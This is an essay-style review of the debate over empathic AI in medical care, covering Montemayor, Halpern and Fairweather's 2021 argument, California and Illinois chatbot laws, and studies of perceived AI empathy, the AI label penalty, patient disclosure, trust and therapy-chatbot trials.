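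Both camps think deception is wrong. Inzlicht and colleagues call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without telling users, and they think it unethical for a technology to depend on people's naivety. That would rule out a companion that a person with dementia mistakes for a friend. The dispute is therefore about patients who know they are talking to an AI. Inzlicht and colleagues still have to show that these patients, not only outside raters, feel cared for and do better over months of use. Montemayor and colleagues have to show that informed patients miss out on the benefits, or that hospitals which adopt these systems cut back on human care. Without evidence of either, they could still appeal to the value of real contact, but a patient who knowingly prefers the machine could reasonably reply that the choice is hers.

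The papers also disagree, less obviously, about what patients will come to expect. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will find ordinary human sympathy disappointing. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) also warns that unrealistic expectations could spill over into human relationships. Patients would then demand more of their nurses, whereas Montemayor and colleagues fear that they will demand less. Both could happen if patients grew harder to please while hospitals gave them fewer human carers. But a rise in complaints about cold doctors would be some evidence against Montemayor and colleagues' 2021 prediction.

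### What the argument permits and forbids

Wagner distinguishes three ways of using AI in care. The distinction helps to apply the 2021 argument, which includes few practical instructions. AI *assists* care when it supports clinicians who remain answerable for how they interpret and talk to the patient. It *mediates* care when it filters or structures communication between clinician and patient, and it *substitutes* for care when it takes over some of the work of relating to the patient.

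The argument is compatible with using AI to assist doctors. On Depresh Mode, Halpern welcomed AI that keeps medical records, a task that she said takes doctors about two and a half hours each evening and keeps their eyes on the screen during visits. The cardiologist Eric Topol hopes more broadly that AI will free doctors to restore the "human touch". Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, argues against Topol that medical AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication than to improve them. Much depends on how hospitals use the time saved, since filling it with more appointments would give each patient no more time with her doctor.

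Companion robots might also spare carers emotional labour. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* notes that robots do not get angry, tired or abusive, as overworked carers sometimes do, and that some research found less stress among carers where residents had Paro, a robotic seal. A small loss of human contact might then be acceptable in exchange for better care. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather could accept the robot as a supplement, provided that nobody was deceived and the carers had more energy for residents afterwards, but not as a reason to employ fewer carers.

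The argument is harder to apply to mediated care, where an AI system passes information between patient and doctor. Suppose a chatbot questions the patient whose headache "just kept coming back" and sends her doctor the summary "recurrent headache, three weeks". The summary omits the anxious phrasing that hinted at her fear. Wagner describes a triage system of this kind, in which a hurried clinician confirms the machine's list instead of asking for the patient's own account. By the 2021 paper's reasoning, this is acceptable only if the doctor still hears the patient tell her story. The paper's position on substitution is clearer. An AI system should not replace the person who breaks bad news or draws out a frightened patient's history, though a patient may use one as a journal.

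### Laws in California and Illinois

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), deals mainly with deception and suicide. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the operator must say it is not. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

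The "reasonable person" test fits the dementia case badly, because someone with dementia may be misled where a reasonable person would not be. The March 2025 draft of the law would have protected them better. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it would have required operators to notify every user at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. It would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a measure very close to one Halpern had proposed the year before. The enacted law contains neither provision. It also doesn't restrict claims to empathy, so a chatbot may tell an adult that it cares about them as long as they know it is a chatbot.

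Halpern publicly supported the bill. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, quotes her praising the senator and his staff for "this first step", but doesn't credit her with helping to write it. The law requires less on suicide than she had wanted. In 2024 she complained that companion apps cut off users who mentioned suicide and gave them only helpline numbers that anyone could find online, with no "warm handoff" to a person. The only measure SB 243 specifies for such users is a referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline.

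California has since added to these rules for children. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which amends the section of SB 243 that contains the main duties (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The new law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). The draft heard that July by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closer to the 2021 argument, because it required operators to prevent chatbots from telling children that they are sentient, conscious or human, and from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently (*Companion chatbots*, 2026).

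Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 barred AI from conducting therapeutic conversations with clients, but let licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary work. This is close to Wagner's distinction between assisting and substituting, and the ban applies even if an informed client consents. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather would let a competent adult use a machine to reflect on their feelings, so the Illinois rule matches their view only where the machine takes the therapist's place. The law also does not cover most of the settings they wrote about, such as a doctor's visit for a headache or the delivery of a cancer diagnosis.

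## What studies show about patients and AI empathy

Montemayor and colleagues predicted that patients who know they are dealing with an AI would not get the clinical benefits of empathy. A direct test would assign some patients to an empathic clinician and others to a system they know is an AI, and compare what the two groups disclose, how well they follow treatment and how they cope. Most researchers have instead measured perceived empathy, meaning how empathic a reply seems to a patient or a rater, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

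### How empathic AI replies seem

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' answers to health questions on the forum Reddit with answers from ChatGPT. Health professionals, who did not know the source of each answer, rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

Many similar comparisons followed. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 of them. In 13, raters found at least one AI chatbot significantly more empathic than the human professionals. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the humans. Thirteen of the 15 studies had data that could be pooled, giving a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. Results varied widely between studies, and the pooled estimate excludes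 one of the two studies that favoured dermatologists because that study lacked the necessary figures.

None of the raters had asked the questions themselves. They were clinicians, students, laypeople or stand-ins for patients, and in 14 of the 15 studies they used unvalidated scales, often consisting of a single question. They judged only written text. Even in the one study where the AI spoke to people at a hospital, the raters read a transcript. Howick, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, points out in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025) that writing gives AI an advantage, since there is no tone of voice or body language to misread. He adds that none of the studies measured harms or looked at whether patients did better.

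These results make it harder to argue that patients would notice something missing from an AI's words. They don't contradict Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, who granted that machines would learn to simulate emotional reasoning.

Raters may like AI replies partly because the models have learned a formula. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the language of support into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing, giving advice and asking a question, and looked at the order in which people and language models used them. A typical AI reply alternates between paraphrasing what the person wrote and validating their feelings, perhaps adds some encouragement, and then gives advice and information. In the first of two samples, this opening pattern fitted 88 to 92% of AI replies, depending on the model, and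 61% of human ones. A longer version of the template fitted 83 to 90% of the AI replies and covered most of their text.

The psychologist Mark Thornton offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He compares AI empathy to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Similarly, a model trained on huge numbers of human messages averages out the clumsiness of individual writers.

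The formula rarely includes questions, which matters because Halpern thinks of clinical empathy as engaged curiosity. In the first sample, GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 5.9% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 10.9% and Qwen 2.5 in 0.9%. A doctor who hears that a headache "just kept coming back" needs to ask about it. A reply that validates the patient's worry and moves on to advice might score well with raters and miss the brother's brain tumour. However, the models were answering single posts with a limit of 150 words, and newer models have since replaced them. Designers can also instruct a model to ask more questions.

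### The AI label penalty

Raters in most of these comparisons did not know which replies came from an AI, whereas the 2021 prediction is about patients who do know. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed 23 studies and found that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate a reply as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it (the AI label penalty). Ong's co-authors include Inzlicht, who defends empathic AI, and Perry, who co-signed the 2024 letter against it, so the two sides agree on the basic findings.

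The cleanest way to measure the penalty is to change only the label on the same text. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in nine studies with 6,282 people, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by an AI. Those who thought a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Even suspecting that the human had used AI lowered the ratings. The penalty appeared mainly in replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Montemayor and colleagues would expect this, since on their account an AI cannot honestly offer either.

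The penalty also appears with medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same answers to questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux. In the first of their two experiments, people rated the answers as less empathic when they were labelled as coming from an AI instead of a doctor (Cohen's d = 0.27, a small effect). Answers labelled as coming from a doctor with AI were rated no better than those labelled as AI alone, which gives hospitals reason to doubt that a supervising clinician will reassure patients.

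An effect of this size is smaller than the advantage AI gets from its wording, which Ong and colleagues estimate at about 0.54 across 19 effect sizes. The studies differ too much to simply subtract one effect from the other, but going by these figures, people might still prefer an AI reply when they know an AI wrote it.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, tested this without deceiving participants. In four studies, participants chose between a human and an AI reply, got what they chose, and rated it. They chose the human reply 57 to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard, including in the fourth study, where they had written about their own lives. The AI's lead was 0.83 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but only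 0.18 when they came from trained crisis responders or from other people whose replies had been picked for their quality.

This is the best evidence against the 2021 prediction, because participants knew the replies came from AI and still felt cared for. But people rated AI replies only when they had chosen AI, so those who most disliked the idea had little effect on the result. Participants were also reading one-off messages from strangers. Wenger and colleagues found that AI replies did not reliably score higher than high-quality human replies on authenticity or on how connected people felt to the responder, and both might matter more to a patient during a long illness.

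People also vary in how strongly they prefer a human. In an experiment that Perry described in Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025), 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human reply, while the other 60% took an immediate one from a chatbot.

### Perry's explanation and a reply to it

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, gives two reasons why the label matters so much. First, people want someone to share their joy or pain, and knowing that an AI produced the words destroys any sense of this. Second, human empathy takes time and emotional effort, so people ration it, and someone who receives it learns that they matter to the person giving it. An AI responds to everyone without this effort, so its attention doesn't show people that they matter to it. Montemayor reviewed Perry's article, which cites the 2021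 paper.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) extends the second reason to the future. Human empathy leads the recipient to expect closeness and commitment later. If the doctor is worried about her headache today, the patient can reasonably expect him to follow up on her scan next week.

Wenger and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. The more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it, and this link tended to be stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that they may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may not naturally consider that its replies take no effort. People therefore do not consistently treat AI empathy as effortless, even when they know its source.

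Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that Perry has described an attitude, and that attitudes can change. They cite an experiment in which researchers told people that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who believed it was caring found it more empathic, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated AI. Tagesson and Stenseke also deny that the value of empathy depends on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy is worth having even if the child doesn't believe that her parent understands her. They expect that an AI devoted to one person and more concerned about them than about anyone else would come to seem genuine.

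This is a good answer to anyone who treats the AI label penalty as permanent. It doesn't affect the argument that AI cannot empathise, which would stand even if every patient believed that it could. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that there may be principled obstacles of that kind. The experiment they cite raises the ethical problem again. If a hospital reduced the penalty by telling patients that its chatbot cares about them, and the chatbot doesn't, patients would benefit because of a false belief. A change of attitude would help the case for AI only if it came from something true, such as long experience of the system being useful.

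### Disclosure

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2021 that patients say more when they sense that a doctor is moved by what they hear. But some people say more to a machine because nobody is there to react. One participant in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental disorders who use language models, had deliberately kept things from a therapist but felt freer to tell ChatGPT. Another gave sexual anxiety as an example of something too embarrassing to raise with a counsellor. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a health-coaching system, participants wrote about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, and said they would normally be less comfortable sharing such things with other people.

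Some older evidence goes beyond interviews. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* describes a study in which military service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard assessment after deployment. However, the standard assessment may have affected their careers, so the absence of a human may not explain the difference.

Experiments with the general public are less favourable to AI. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 adults to imagine a mental health consultation ending with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant,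 and I would not read much into it, because many people in the online doctor group thought they were chatting with a machine. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, tested whether shame affects the choice in an experiment with 249 people, and found that participants were no keener on AI when the illness was AIDS than when it was heart disease.

The results may conflict because the studies involved different people. The interviews and the field study involved people already using an AI system, while the experiments asked a wider group to imagine a situation. Someone who has never hidden a symptom out of shame may not guess how much easier it would be to type it. So AI probably helps a minority of patients disclose, and they don't have to believe it cares for this to happen. This counts against the claim that disclosure depends on empathy.

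But what a patient tells a chatbot at home helps with the diagnosis only if it reaches a clinician. None of these studies tested whether patients give a fuller or more accurate history to an AI than to an empathic doctor.

### Trust and adherence

The evidence on trust mostly supports the 2021 prediction. In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, people were less willing to follow the same advice when they believed an AI had been involved, with or without a doctor's supervision (d of at least 0.31). They were no less curious about the supposed AI service, since 18.5% saved a link to it, compared with 19.3% for the doctors' service.

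Guo and Chen's participants also trusted a human physician's diagnosis more than an AI's. Yet they did not rate their relationship with the physician higher, or feel better after the consultation. This suggests they doubted the AI's competence more than its concern for them. If so, better diagnoses might close the gap in trust without a gain in empathy. Explaining the diagnosis raised trust in both physicians and AI, so designers can already try to raise trust by having AI explain its diagnoses.

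Neither experiment measured adherence, such as whether patients took their tablets or came back for tests. The closest evidence is from a six-week trial of a therapy app by McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app, Limbic Care, or to digital workbooks with the same exercises. App users opened their materials 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on them. An AI can evidently keep people coming back to a treatment, although some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app, and the workbooks were a weak comparison.

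### Coping with distress and illness

The best-known results on distress come from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report giving Therabot to some of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and putting the others on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures may overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list may have improved too.

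Users also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). This is striking because they knew it was a chatbot. But nobody in the trial was assigned to a human therapist, so this comparison is much weaker than the one with the waiting list. The trial also didn't isolate the effect of empathy. The researchers credit Therabot's success to its basis in proven therapies, its constant availability and its open-ended conversation, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. They also warn that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis without a clinician's oversight.

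The Limbic trial comes closer to testing what Montemayor and colleagues predicted. They thought an informed patient would get from an AI roughly what she would get from a smart journal, and the trial compared an AI app with digital workbooks, which are similar to journals. The app, Limbic Care, added warm, open-ended conversation to the exercises. The conversation made the treatment more engaging, but overall, users' anxiety and depression fell by about as much as with the workbooks, as the 2021 paper would lead one to expect. Users who chose the app's guided therapy sessions saw a larger fall in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

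Without a human comparison, we cannot tell whether an empathic therapist would have done better than either. A newer trial by Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, also lacked a human comparison. It assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone.

These three trials recruited people for their psychological symptoms. None of them followed patients who had just received a cancer diagnosis or other bad news, which is when Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather thought empathy helped people cope. The closest case is a participant in *A Conditional Companion* who talked to an AI every day while supporting their father through a cancer diagnosis and asked it how to stop worrying.
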